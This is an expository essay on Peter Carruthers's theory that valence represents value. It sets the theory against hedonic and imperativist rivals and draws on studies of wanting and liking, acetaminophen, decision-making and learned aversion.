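# Peter Carruthers on valence as a representation of value

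## What is valence, and what does it do in decisions and learning?

Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a feeling. A toothache has negative valence, and a cold drink on a hot day has positive valence. Psychologists also use the word for what makes grief feel bad and joy feel good. Researchers want to know what kind of mental state valence is, whether it is the same in a toothache as in grief, and how it affects what people and animals do.

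Peter Carruthers is a philosopher at the University of Maryland who builds his theories of the mind on psychology and neuroscience. In *Valence and Value* (2018), he proposed that valence represents things as good or bad, somewhat as vision represents them as red or round. He has developed this view, now known as evaluativism, in later papers and in the books *Human Motives* (2024) and *Explaining our Actions* (2025).

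### The parts of an affective state

An affective state is a pain, a pleasure, an emotion, a mood or a felt desire. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) says that most affective states have four parts, and that the fear of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear has all four.

When a hiker sees a bear, a mental process called appraisal assesses what the bear means for something the hiker values, in this case staying alive. Appraisal is usually fast and unconscious, and it need not resemble a judgement. For example, any object that suddenly looms will set off fear. Appraisals of food and water also take account of the state of the body, and the appraisal behind pain depends almost entirely on the body.

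Appraisal then sets off arousal, meaning bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat, sweating and a release of adrenaline. Many of these begin before the hiker is conscious of the bear. Arousal differs from pleasantness, since joy and rage are both high in arousal while contentment and depression are low.

Appraisal also triggers an urge to act. The hiker's face shows fear and the legs prepare to run, or else freeze, unless the hiker suppresses these movements. Finally, the encounter is unpleasant, and this unpleasantness is its valence.

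Carruthers holds that valence is a mental representation, which is a state of mind that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The hiker's visual experience represents a bear, and it would be wrong if the dark shape were a boulder. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to be afraid. Valence is often conscious in this sense, but Carruthers denies that it has to be. *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) gives the example of the reward signals that sugar and fat send from the gut to regions deep in the brain. Another of his examples is a proof-reader who comes across the word "island" and is suddenly daydreaming about a Caribbean holiday. On his account, the memory was unconscious at first and became conscious because its positive valence drew attention to it.

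### Urges, and the difference between wanting and liking

According to Carruthers, the appraisal causes both the hiker's urge to get away and the negative valence of the fear, and neither has to cause the other. He rejects both the idea that fear is unpleasant because it is an urge to get away and the idea that the hiker feels the urge because the fear is unpleasant. The urge and the valence do affect each other afterwards. Holding back an urge takes effort, which is unpleasant, and an action that repeatedly has pleasant results becomes a habit.

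The best evidence for the separation comes from research on "wanting" and "liking", which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge pioneered. An animal can work for something it neither enjoys nor expects to enjoy. It can also enjoy a sugar solution without making any effort to get it. For example, rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, will not look for food, but they still lick their lips when sugar is put on their tongues.

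Carruthers treats liking as positive valence and "wanting" as the urge that comes directly from appraisal. This makes "wanting" narrower than the everyday word. Someone who longs to see an old friend imagines the meeting as good, so valence is involved, but "wanting" in the technical sense can drive a person towards something that doesn't appeal to them at all. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward, who think valence is a kind of command, had used the same findings to argue against evaluativism. Carruthers replies that the findings are among the main evidence for distinguishing urge from valence.

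They do show that motivation can occur without pleasure, but they don't settle whether valence motivates action directly. Carruthers has changed his view on this. In 2018 he wrote that both theories he was comparing make valence "directly motivating". By 2023 he thought that valence influences action indirectly, by shaping decisions, which produce intentions, which in turn produce action. It can also draw attention to the thing evaluated, which strengthens existing urges.

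### Is valence one thing?

*Valence and Value* depends on two assumptions. One is that valence is a single natural kind, a category that exists in nature and not just in how we classify things. If so, the badness of a toothache and the badness of grief are the same sort of state, with the same sorts of causes and effects. The other is that valence plays a basic part in motivating every sort of intentional action. Carruthers admits that he has not fully defended either assumption, and says only that "if this turns out to be true", philosophers urgently need to know what valence is.

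Some of the evidence that valence is a single natural kind is anatomical. Very different pleasures and displeasures involve overlapping brain regions, including the ventral striatum, the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate and especially the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But in 2023 Carruthers qualified this, writing that positive valence depends mostly on the ventral striatum and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, and negative valence mostly on the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. He concluded that pleasure and displeasure are two different types of representation whose sizes the brain can compare directly. This is in slight tension with the claim that valence is one natural kind. Perhaps they are two species of a single kind, but then what they do has to unite them, since their anatomy is largely separate.

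The effects of expectation provide another sort of evidence. People who expect a wine to taste good enjoy it more, and people who expect a smell to be body odour dislike it more. Expecting a pain to be mild makes it milder (the placebo effect), and expecting it to be severe makes it worse (the nocebo effect). Beliefs seem to adjust the same component in all these cases. This evidence calls for some caution, because expectation also changes things other than valence, including what people see and hear.

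The most striking evidence comes from the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol, or Tylenol), which reduces activity in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate when people feel rejected. Some patients with lesions in those areas report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it. In *Over-the-Counter Relief from Pains and Pleasures Alike*, Durso, Luttrell and Way tested whether the drug also dulls pleasure. In a double-blind experiment, they gave students either 1,000 milligrams of it or a placebo. An hour later the students rated 40 photographs from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive), then went through them again and rated the strength of their own emotional reactions from 0 to 10.

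In the 2014 manuscript, which analyses 77 students, those on acetaminophen gave the most unpleasant pictures an average rating of −3.25, against −3.74 on placebo. They gave the most pleasant pictures +2.58, against +3.21. Ratings of neutral pictures did not differ. The version published in 2015 has slightly different figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Acetaminophen May Reduce Both Pain and Pleasure* reports 82 participants, with average emotional reactions to the most extreme pictures of 5.85 on the drug and 6.76 on placebo. A second experiment, with 85 people, repeated the result. Participants also judged how blue each photograph was, and the drug did not affect those judgments, so it had not simply made them reluctant to use the ends of a scale.

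One drug weakened both pleasure and displeasure, as one would expect if they shared a component. But the effects were only about half a point on an eleven-point scale. The drug may also have reduced emotional intensity in general, including arousal, in which case the result is not specifically about valence.

Later studies have had mixed results. Garrison, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing*, gave students the same dose and found no change in the brain's electrical response to emotional pictures among the 143 with usable data. In *A Social Analgesic?*, an experiment from 2019, people on the drug took less personal pleasure in reading about other people's good experiences, but did not rate those experiences as significantly less positive. This fits Carruthers's view better than the original study did, because the drug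 seems to have reduced the feeling more than the judgement. In *Social pain*, a systematic review from 2025, all the acetaminophen studies covered found that the drug eases the pain of rejection. Physiological results are less consistent. Brain scans in one study showed a weaker response to rejection, while *Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses* reports an effect on behaviour but none on the heart or the brain's electrical activity.

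### How imagined options compete

Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend Saturday hiking or visiting a sister. On Carruthers's account, they imagine each option, and the brain's valuation networks respond to the imagined scene much as they would to a real one, with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. That response becomes part of the imagined scene, so the hike seems appealing or tiresome. If no existing goal gets in the way, the person generally chooses the option with the higher overall valence. Carruthers doesn't think this way of deciding is unique to humans, since some birds can also plan several steps ahead.

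Likelihood and effort matter as well. Suppose, for illustration, that the hike would be worth 8 in good weather and nothing in rain, that the chance of good weather is one half, and that the effort subtracts 1. The hike's expected value is then 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3. A visit that is certain to be worth 5 and takes the same effort has an expected value of 4, so it is the better choice. Valence enters the calculation twice, as the value of the outcome and as the unpleasantness of the effort.

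Carruthers and many neuroscientists have called valence a common currency because it allows a person to weigh taking a walk against having a conversation. In 2023 he preferred to call it a "common scale", because positive and negative valence are not two ends of a single dimension. He returned to the older phrase in *Decision-Making and Goals*, a chapter of *Explaining our Actions* (2025), where he describes valence as the common currency of *all* decision-making.

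In the same book, Carruthers explains desire in terms of pleasure. He holds that to desire something, in the felt sense, is to represent it in a way that includes anticipatory pleasure. This reverses a popular theory, held by Christine Korsgaard and Derek Parfit among other philosophers, which explains pleasure in terms of desire: a pleasure is an experience that one wants to have or to continue. Carruthers objects that people enjoy finishing an onerous task without wanting the finishing to continue or wanting another such task.

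If valence determines which option people choose, people who lack it should choose badly even when they judge well. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal or ventromedial prefrontal cortex seem to fit this description. Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa described patients who remained intelligent and could reason sensibly about what a person ought to do, but made ruinous decisions in their own lives. In the team's gambling task, such patients kept drawing cards from decks that paid well at first but lost money in the long run, in some cases even after working out which decks were bad.

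A 2005 study by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah complicated this explanation. It found that patients with ventromedial damage played normally once the experimenters had reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The patients' difficulty may therefore lie in revising a first impression, which is still a fault in evaluation but differs from having no valence to guide a choice.

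### Actions that seem to lack feeling

People do many things without any noticeable pleasure or displeasure. Carruthers accounts for some of these by denying that they result from decisions. *Which actions?* gives the example of a professional tennis player who begins to return a serve before consciously seeing where the ball is going. Afterwards the player may sincerely say "I decided to drive my return down the line", but there was no such decision. Habits are similar, as are actions that an affective state causes directly, such as turning to run from a sudden threat. People tend to mistake actions of this last kind for a means to an end.

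Intentions are harder to accommodate, because Carruthers agrees that they are "cold" states, distinct from felt desires, and that they do move people to act. In his discussion of self-control in *The Will*, he answers that intentions result from decisions that valence has already influenced, and that they keep interacting with feeling afterwards. Progress towards a goal is pleasant and obstacles are unpleasant, so a student who intends to study for a test may find the thought of a video game slightly less pleasant because playing would get in the way. The intention also directs the student's attention to the textbook and suppresses competing thoughts, neither of which requires valence.

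Moral beliefs can look like the clearest case of motivation without feeling. For example, someone might give back extra change because keeping it would be wrong, and feel almost nothing. Carruthers can reply that evaluative beliefs raise or lower valence, as beliefs about a wine do, so the thought of keeping the money becomes a little unpleasant. He also holds that conscious valence is easy to miss and that valence can be unconscious. This reply is consistent, but if people can have valence without noticing it, their reports of feeling nothing are not evidence against the theory. A real test needs an independent measure, such as the effects of brain damage or drugs.

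### Shenhav's affective gradient

The psychologist Amitai Shenhav defends a similar view in *The affective gradient hypothesis*. Shenhav proposes that affect is the only form of value behind motivated behaviour, whereas many models of decision-making include a "cold" estimate of value that feelings may inform or disturb. For example, a researcher writing a grant application has several possible futures in mind, such as submitting on time, missing the deadline, eating lunch or reading a new email. The researcher has some feeling about each, which is stronger when the outcome seems near or likely. Each available action makes some of these futures more likely and others less likely, and the researcher moves towards the better feelings and away from the worse ones. Like Carruthers, Shenhav excludes habits from the account.

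Carruthers and Shenhav disagree about how feelings lead to behaviour. For Carruthers, options compete on a common scale and the winner becomes an intention, which is a real and separate state. Shenhav thinks that feelings about different outcomes can act on behaviour in parallel, without being converted into a single quantity, and that a goal is just a pattern that emerges from them. Shenhav predicts that if people can't compare feelings directly, they will have trouble judging regret purely as the difference between what they chose and the best alternative. A common scale ought to make that judgement easier, so experiments on regret could help decide between the two accounts.

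### Learning from valence

Valence also changes what people and animals will value later. In Carruthers's example, before someone bites into an apple, an appraisal process retrieves the value stored for apples and predicts how pleasant this one will be. If the apple is more pleasant than predicted, an error signal raises the stored value a little, and if it is less pleasant, the stored value falls. This is evaluative learning, and Carruthers thinks almost all living creatures are capable of it, including snails. The learner need not be conscious of the stimulus.

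Carruthers states the process in words. It closely matches a standard formula from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from numerical scores called rewards:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the value expected, r is the reward received, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience changes the expectation. The difference r − V is the prediction error. Suppose someone expects an apple to be worth 4, it feels like a 6, and α is 0.25. The error is 2, so the expectation rises by a quarter of that, 0.5, to 4.5. If a second apple also feels like a 6, the error is 1.5 and the expectation rises by 0.375 to 4.875. With each further apple of the same quality, the error shrinks by a quarter and the expectation approaches 6.

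In this comparison, valence corresponds to r when the person is eating the apple and to V when the person is looking forward to it. It differs from the prediction error, since both apples felt like a 6 even though the error fell from 2 to 1.5, and an apple exactly as good as expected produces no error but is still pleasant to eat. Research on dopamine supports the distinction. Many dopamine neurons behave as an error signal should, firing when a reward is better than expected and no longer responding to it once the animal can predict it. Rats with hardly any dopamine still seem to like sugar.

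Some researchers do connect feeling with prediction error. Shenhav mentions accounts on which happiness reflects an accumulation of these errors, so that people are happy when life has been going better than they expected. That may well be true of moods, and Carruthers could accept it by saying that people also appraise the run of good surprises, and that this appraisal produces the pleasant mood.

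The match with the formula is loose in places. Reward in the formula is usually one number that can be positive or negative, whereas Carruthers now thinks that pleasure and displeasure are separate magnitudes. Some learning is also far more abrupt than in the apple case. A person who eats chicken salad in the evening and wakes up vomiting may be unable to eat chicken for weeks. That single experience has changed the value of chicken almost completely, which would require a learning rate close to 1. The person's mind also had to search back through the previous day's meals for a likely cause before changing the value, and the formula has no term for that search.

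## Why say that valence represents value, and what value does it represent?

Carruthers holds that pleasure and displeasure represent their objects as, respectively, good or bad to some degree. The object is whatever the feeling is about, such as a taste, a bear or a friend's wedding. On his view, this representation resembles perception and needs no concept of goodness or badness. In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"*, a short piece about his book, Carruthers (2024) gives the example of a ripe strawberry. The pleasure represents the taste as good, so eating more seems worthwhile.

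A representation is nonconceptual if a person or animal can have it without the matching concept. Carruthers compares valence with the perception of number. Someone who glances at about thirty dots on a screen gets an impression of how many there are without counting, and can tell that there are more than on a screen with ten. Babies and monkeys get similar impressions, although they have no concept of thirty. Psychologists call this representation an analogue magnitude, because it grows and shrinks with the quantity it represents, as the liquid in a thermometer does with temperature. Valence would represent value in the same way, so a dog could find chicken better than biscuits without having a concept of goodness.

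People who do have the concept usually apply it. In one of Carruthers's examples, the pleasure of anticipating a slice of chocolate cake leads someone to judge that eating it would be good. The judgement follows by default, but a person can withhold it. An ex-smoker may be sure that a cigarette would be a bad idea and still find the thought of one appealing, much as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

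The comparison with number also supports Carruthers's claim that valence is not sensory. Monkeys can match quantities across different senses, so an impression of number need not belong to sight or hearing, and valence likewise attaches to tastes, sounds and memories. José Araya, a philosopher of emotion, disagrees and argues that valence comes from the brain's perception of the body's internal condition. If he is right, pleasure at a friend's wedding is partly a perception of one's own body, and it is less obvious that the pleasure represents the wedding as good. But joy and rage both make the heart race, so a bodily theory must rely on some subtler difference between them.

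### The hedonic account

The rival that Carruthers considered in *Valence and Value* is the hedonic account, which holds that pleasantness is an intrinsic quality of an experience, one it has in itself and not because it represents anything. On this view, the strawberry's taste has a pleasant quality that is attractive but is not about the strawberry. Carolyn Morillo and Aaron Smuts have defended views of this type.

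Carruthers agrees that conscious pleasure feels like something. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he says that a person experiences pleasure and displeasure simply as qualities that come in degrees and resemble each other more or less closely. But he thinks the same of colours, and the look of red still represents something. So the dispute is about whether the pleasant quality represents anything, and introspection alone is unlikely to settle it.

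Carruthers first argues that feelings are mostly about the world. A football supporter is pleased about the victory, and a frightened hiker finds the bear bad, not just the experience of seeing it. Moods are a harder case because they often have no obvious object, though Carruthers thinks a depressed person's mood is about the world in general. A hedonist can answer that the mind binds the pleasant quality to its representation of the victory, so that the victory itself seems delightful. This explains why the feeling seems to be about the victory, but it brings the hedonist closer to Carruthers, because a quality that regularly makes things seem good already does much of what Carruthers expects a representation of goodness to do.

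Another argument is that if choices aim at pleasant experiences, an animal that makes choices would seem to need some way of representing its own experiences. Researchers disagree about whether any animal besides humans can represent mental states, yet even snails can learn what to seek and avoid. Representing food as good would require much less of an animal.

Carruthers also points out that people die for causes whose success they will never see. A revolutionary who expects to be shot tomorrow cannot be looking forward to the pleasure of living in a free country. The hedonist could suggest that the revolutionary wants to avoid a few hours of guilt, but this is not a very convincing explanation of why people give up their lives.

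Carruthers himself gives a better reply to both arguments in *Human Motives*, where he describes a "new" hedonism that doesn't require anyone to believe that an option will bring pleasure later. The revolutionary finds it pleasant now to imagine a free country, and this pleasure becomes part of the imagined future and makes it attractive. An animal can choose in the same way without thinking about its own experiences. So the two arguments count against the traditional idea that people and animals pursue future feelings, but they don't refute the hedonic account of what pleasure is.

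The argument from appraisal is a stronger objection to hedonism. The appraisal behind the hiker's fear responds to the bear's size, distance and direction of travel. It would be odd if the mind assessed the world in this detail and then made choices that aimed only at feelings. A hedonist can reply that an effect need not represent its cause, since sunburn varies with exposure to the sun but does not represent the sun. But decision-making seems to use valence as information about which options are worth taking, whereas nothing in the body uses the redness of sunburn as information about sunlight.

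Finally, valence can be unconscious, as in the brain's response to reward signals from the gut. Representations can easily be unconscious, but it is harder to understand how a felt quality could exist when nobody feels it. The hedonist can either accept unfelt pleasant qualities or say that these unconscious states are not really pleasures. The second answer sounds more natural, but if unconscious states that are not pleasures help to guide choices, then felt pleasure is not the common currency of all decisions.

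### Giving a kidney to a brother

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to give a kidney to her brother, who will die without one. She imagines the operation and the weeks of recovery, which is unpleasant. She imagines her brother at home and well, which is pleasant, and then his funeral, which is far more unpleasant to imagine than the operation. She decides to donate.

On the hedonic account, the thought of her brother's recovery has a pleasant quality and the thought of his funeral has a very unpleasant one. These qualities make one option attractive and the other repulsive, but they are not about her brother. On Carruthers's account, her pleasure represents his recovery as good and her displeasure represents his death as bad. She donates because his survival seems good to her.

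Suppose someone offers her a pill that would make her forget her brother and feel perfectly content. If she cared only about her future feelings, she should take it, since it would spare her the grief and the surgery. She would very probably refuse. Traditional hedonism has trouble explaining her refusal, but the new hedonism can explain it. When she imagines taking the pill, she also imagines her brother dying alone, and that thought is horrible now, whatever she would feel afterwards. Carruthers would say that the same thought represents his death as very bad. The new hedonism and Carruthers's view both predict that she will refuse the pill and donate the kidney, so her choice cannot show which of them is right.

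### Altruism and duty in *Human Motives*

*Human Motives* is mainly about motivational hedonism, the claim that we do everything to gain pleasure or avoid displeasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this claim becomes trivial if it is true by definition, and suggests that hedonists may instead mean it as an empirical conjecture that pleasure and pain underlie even motives like wanting to make one's spouse happy or to preserve the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile. Carruthers takes the conjecture seriously because his common-currency view of decisions seems to support it.

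Carruthers argues that the conclusion depends on what pleasure is. If it is an intrinsically good quality of experience, then motivational hedonism is true and the woman's gift is not really altruistic. If it is a representation of value, her pleasure presents her brother's survival as worth bringing about, and this is an altruistic motive. Duty works similarly. To someone who has made a promise, keeping it can seem good in itself and breaking it can seem bad, without any thought of guilt or satisfaction. Carruthers is therefore a pluralist, who thinks that people are moved by many different things even though these all compete through valence.

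The hedonic account may not imply motivational hedonism. Once the hedonist drops the claim that people must expect future pleasure, pleasure could be just the mechanism by which the woman's brain selects an option, while her aim is still to save her brother. Carruthers can respond that, on the hedonic account, the option attracts her because of its pleasant quality, which has nothing to do with her brother. This seems a fair point about what attracts her, but it doesn't prove that pleasure is her goal. Evaluativism makes altruism easier to understand, though it may not be the only theory that allows it.

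### When is a feeling correct?

If pleasure represents things as good, then pleasure can be wrong. Carruthers accepts that desires can be wrong too. Philosophers usually say that a belief should fit the world, whereas the world has to fit a desire. On this view, someone who wants rain on a dry day is unsatisfied but not mistaken. Carruthers thinks that felt desires are more like beliefs, because the anticipatory pleasure in them represents an outcome as good, and the outcome may not be good. On his account, the world has to fit intentions and the urges that come with affective states.

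In 2018 Carruthers doubted that there was any natural property for valence to track. Goodness does not seem to be a natural property like mass or temperature, and a representation of something that doesn't exist can hardly be accurate. So he proposed a subjective test, on which the valence of an object is correct if only the object contributed to it. By this test, someone who enjoys a dull meeting partly because the sun has come out is misrepresenting the meeting.

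His example of such a mistake comes from an experiment on drinks. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, asked volunteers to say whether neutral faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each neutral face, the screen showed a smiling or an angry one, which nobody reported seeing. According to Scientific American, there were 39 volunteers and the hidden faces appeared for a twenty-fifth of a second. When the volunteers were then given a lemon-lime drink, the thirsty ones drank more than twice as much after smiling faces as after angry ones. In a variation of the experiment, very thirsty people were willing to pay up to three times as much after smiling faces. The faces had no apparent effect on people who weren't thirsty.

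On the subjective test, the drink's valence was incorrect because a face had contributed to it. This assumes that the smiles changed valence, but they might only have strengthened the urge to drink. In a 2018 follow-up by the same research group, *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, people again drank more after happy faces, especially if they were thirsty, but their ratings of the drinks did not change. That looks more like "wanting" than liking. The prices are better evidence for Carruthers, because naming a price is a decision and he thinks decisions depend on valence. But this interpretation already assumes part of his theory.

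The experiment is also weaker evidence for unconscious valence than it may appear. As *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* explains, Winkielman and colleagues inferred that the feelings were unconscious because expressive faces are known to cause feelings, yet the volunteers' ratings of their moods had not changed. A faint or very short conscious feeling might not show up in such ratings. The 2018 follow-up also found no effect on mood, but according to its discussion, proving the absence of an effect would ideally take much larger samples.

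### Adaptive value

By 2023 Carruthers had changed his view, and he now thinks that valence represents adaptive value. Something has adaptive value if it tends to help an organism survive and reproduce, or if it is a sign of something that does. Adaptive value is a natural property, so valence can represent it accurately or inaccurately.

Carruthers's argument uses theories of representation from the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Robert Rupert. Roughly, a state represents something if it carries information about it and if carrying that information explains why the state has the role it does. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but they don't represent its age for the tree, because nothing in the tree uses that information. Valence seems to satisfy both conditions. It results from appraisals that are sensitive to what helps and harms the organism, so it carries information about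 adaptive value. And choosing the more pleasant option is useful only because pleasure tends to go with what is beneficial. If pleasure came at random, it wouldn't help the organism choose or learn, and natural selection would not have given it this role.

Appraisals are sensitive to adaptive value because of what psychologists call reinforcers and punishers. Natural selection set the value of primary reinforcers, which include eating when hungry, drinking when thirsty, orgasm and, in humans, signs that other people like or admire us. Primary punishers include injury, nausea, immediate danger and signs of hatred or disrespect. Learning can later change these values. Secondary reinforcers and punishers get their value from learning, because they accompany or predict primary ones. Money is an example, and Carruthers suggests that it helps to think of a person's goals this way too.

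Learned food aversion shows both how something becomes a secondary punisher and how valence can misrepresent value. In 1955 John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats water sweetened with saccharin and exposed them to gamma radiation, which made them ill. Afterwards the rats avoided saccharin, although it had not harmed them. On the adaptive account, the rats' aversion misrepresents saccharin as bad. The system that produced the aversion is still useful, because in the wild a sick animal has usually eaten something harmful.

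The adaptive test and the subjective test sometimes give different results. Antifreeze tastes sweet and can kill. If someone enjoys the taste and nothing else adds to the pleasure, the pleasure is correct by the subjective test but badly wrong by the adaptive one. Or suppose a dehydrated person finds water less appealing than they should, and a hidden smile makes it seem exactly as good as it is for them. This valence is incorrect by the subjective test, because the smile contributed to it, but correct by the adaptive one. The adaptive test seems better in both cases if the purpose of valence is to guide choices about the world.

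Carruthers's move from a single scale of value to separate scales for good and bad also affects how much valence can represent. Suppose some honey seems good to degree 7 and the bee stings involved in getting it seem bad to degree 5. A single scale would record only the difference, 2, which a mildly pleasant snack might also get, while two scales would record both the 7 and the 5. However, Carruthers also writes that positive valence indicates an overall *balance* of valuable over disvaluable properties, which suggests that the subtraction has already happened. He adds that people can often separate the good from the bad by shifting their attention, so perhaps the honey and the stings each get their own valence before the person compares them.

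### Does adaptive value leave room for altruism?

Carruthers explains adaptive value in terms of inclusive fitness, a measure of reproductive success that includes an organism's effects on its relatives as well as its own offspring. This may seem to undermine what he says about altruism, because if the woman's pleasure at her brother's recovery represents inclusive fitness, she might seem to be donating a kidney for the sake of her genes.

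He avoids this conclusion by saying that valence does not represent adaptive value "as such". Someone who sees a glass of water is seeing H₂O, but it doesn't look like H₂O to them, and they may never have heard of hydrogen. In the same way, the woman sees her brother's recovery simply as good, not as something good for her genes. Her motive can therefore be altruistic even if evolution explains why she has it.

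Altruism towards strangers is more of a problem for this view. Someone who anonymously gives a kidney to a person they will never meet may gain nothing in inclusive fitness and may lose a little. If so, they are still an altruist, but their pleasure in the idea represents the gift as better than it is. The same would apply to anyone who finds it good to keep a promise that nobody else knows about when keeping it is to their disadvantage. One possible defence is that helping people and keeping promises are beneficial on the whole, so valence can be right about the general kind of act even when a particular act reduces fitness. But the theory then needs a rule for deciding which kind an act belongs to. It also needs to distinguish correctness in this biological sense from moral correctness, since a feeling could be wrong about fitness and still lead someone to do the right thing.

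Another question is whether valence needs to represent value at all. In *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones argue that anyone who thinks emotions represent value has to show that this representation is necessary to explain something. The argument from adaptive value is a serious attempt to do that for valence. A sceptic could say that separate processes detect sugar, injury and insults, and that valence only ranks the options without representing anything about them. But a ranking that covers all of these is useful only if it reflects something they have in common, and their effect on fitness is a plausible candidate. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), who accept Carruthers's general approach to representation, pose a more difficult challenge. In *The informational profile of valence*, they apply what they consider the best theory of representation to the role of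 pleasant and unpleasant states, and conclude that these states contain commands, not evaluations.

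## Could valence be a command instead?

Imperativism is the theory that valence is a command. On this view, a toothache is unpleasant because it contains something like the order "less of this!", and the experience of a cold drink is pleasant because it contains something like "more of this!". Imperativists such as Luca Barlassina agree with Carruthers that all affective states share one kind of valence and that valence has content, which the hedonic account denies. They disagree with him about what kind of content it has.

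Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, argue that mental states, like sentences, can describe or command, and that pleasure and displeasure are commands. The description "The door is closed" is true or false, and a listener who accepts it forms a belief. The command "Close the door!" is neither true nor false, and a listener who accepts it becomes motivated to close the door.

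### What the command is about

In Manolo Martínez's 2011 version, the command is about the world. When someone's hand is under scalding water, their experience describes a disturbance in the hand and also commands them to make that disturbance stop. Carruthers objects that this kind of theory confuses valence with the urge to act, which he treats as a separate effect of appraisal.

Barlassina and Hayward reject this version too. They point out that a person with depression may lie in bed all day, feeling miserable, without any urge to change the world. In *Loopy Regulations* (2019), they also describe rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala. The rats' facial expressions suggest that they enjoy salty tastes, but they refuse all but very weak salt solutions. It is hard to see how their pleasure could be a command to get more salt.

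Colin Klein suggested that the command is about an experience. Pain would then involve a sensation and a separate state that commands the person to get rid of it. Barlassina and Hayward ask which state is the unpleasant one. If the command is unpleasant, the person is commanded to get rid of a neutral sensation but not the unpleasant state. If the sensation is unpleasant, a command to have more of a sensation should likewise make that sensation pleasant. But a smoker can crave the feeling of smoke in the throat, get it, and not enjoy it.

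In their own theory, reflexive imperativism, the command is part of the experience it is about. The pain of the scalded hand is a single experience that represents a burning disturbance and also has the content "less of me!", where "me" means the whole experience. A pleasant taste has the content "more of me!". Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, explains that "me" refers to a type of experience, so another mouthful of the same food can satisfy the command.

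Carruthers raises, but doesn't press, the objection that a command about an experience is too sophisticated for a snail because it has to refer to a mental state. The command could point to the experience, as the word "this" does, without the snail having any concept of experience.

### Does a command motivate by itself?

Imperativism is attractive mainly because it seems to explain why feelings motivate people. The sight of an apple makes someone reach for it only if they want an apple. Pain seems different, because saying that it hurts already explains why someone wants it to stop. This makes sense if unpleasantness is a command, since accepting a command means being motivated to carry it out. But a description of something as bad seems to leave open whether the person cares.

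The reflexive version also explains why people take painkillers. In one of Barlassina and Hayward's examples, a woman with a sprained ankle takes a painkiller, which doesn't heal the ankle. If her displeasure only represented the ankle as bad, taking the pill would be a strange choice. Carruthers can reply that she also appraises the pain itself as bad, or that she finds it pleasant to imagine an evening without it.

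In a related example, someone bites into a habanero and gulps down milk, knowing that the pepper has not damaged their mouth. Barlassina and Hayward argue that this knowledge should have cancelled the evaluation "there is bad damage in my mouth", but that it has no bearing on the command "less of this sensation!". This is a bigger problem for a theory on which the unpleasantness represents damage than for Carruthers, who allows that something can go on seeming bad when the person knows better. He still has to explain why the decision to drink milk follows the feeling and not the belief, and his answer is that decisions generally work by comparing valences.

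In 2018, when he was arguing against the hedonic account, Carruthers accepted that valence motivates action directly. He now holds that it works mainly through decisions, and he doesn't think this puts him at a disadvantage against imperativism. When someone makes a choice, the brain might select the option with the highest value or the one with the strongest command, and in both cases valence affects action through the decision.

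Barlassina and Hayward come close to conceding this. In their example of a man eating a brownie, the command "more of me!" does not itself make him take another bite. His decision-making system has to work out that another bite is the best way to get more of the experience. So in their theory, valence directly motivates him only to get more of the experience, and it affects his eating indirectly, as it does for Carruthers.

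A command for more of an experience also creates a puzzle about imagination. If imagining pizza is pleasant because it has the content "more of me!", a hungry person could obey by imagining more pizza. Barlassina replies that the decision-making system treats real and imagined tastings as the same type of experience, and that only ordering the pizza answers the question of what to order. This works, but the question the person is trying to answer now explains much of what the command was supposed to explain.

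Carruthers warns that if valence is a command about experience, and all decisions depend on valence, then motivational hedonism is true. To explain why some people die for a cause, Barlassina says that they identify with a group that will outlive them, and can therefore imagine enjoying its future. Barlassina cites research in which extreme self-sacrifice follows intense shared experiences that make people feel at one with their group. This explanation may be right about some soldiers and insurgents, but it fits less well with a person who gives a kidney to a stranger.

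### Carruthers's case against imperativism

Carruthers first argues that commands are unnecessary. If he is right about adaptive value, imperativists must accept that valence at least represents value, and a command would then be an extra. Evaluative learning, for example, needs only stored values, so the brain need not also store the strength of a command.

This argument depends entirely on the claim that valence represents value. An imperativist who rejects that claim can describe the same learning using only commands, as Martínez and Barlassina do. In their example, someone expects to love a carambola, finds it disappointing and is less excited by the next one. They say the experience weakened a command to get more carambola. Neither description is obviously simpler.

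Carruthers also argues from the location of valence in the brain. If valence were a command to do something, he would expect to find it near the areas that plan movements, such as premotor cortex, or in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps keep goals active. Instead, it depends mostly on orbitofrontal cortex and deeper brain regions. According to the neuroscience he draws on, orbitofrontal cortex registers how good an outcome is, and nearby areas combine this with likelihood and effort. The anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex select an action only after that.

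Martínez and Barlassina answer that the command "get less of this!" doesn't specify how to comply, so it is neither an instruction to the muscles nor a plan. It isn't an intention either, since an exhausted marathon runner can have a strong command to stop and still intend to finish. So imperativism does not predict that valence will be in the brain areas Carruthers names. This is a good reply, but it leaves imperativists without a clear prediction about where valence should be, so brain scans can't do much to support their theory either.

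The remaining argument is about attention. People often can't stop looking at a gruesome accident, and may say that they looked *because* it was so horrible. If the horror had the content "less of me!", it should have made them look away. Carruthers argues that bad things are important to know about, so representing something as bad attracts attention to it.

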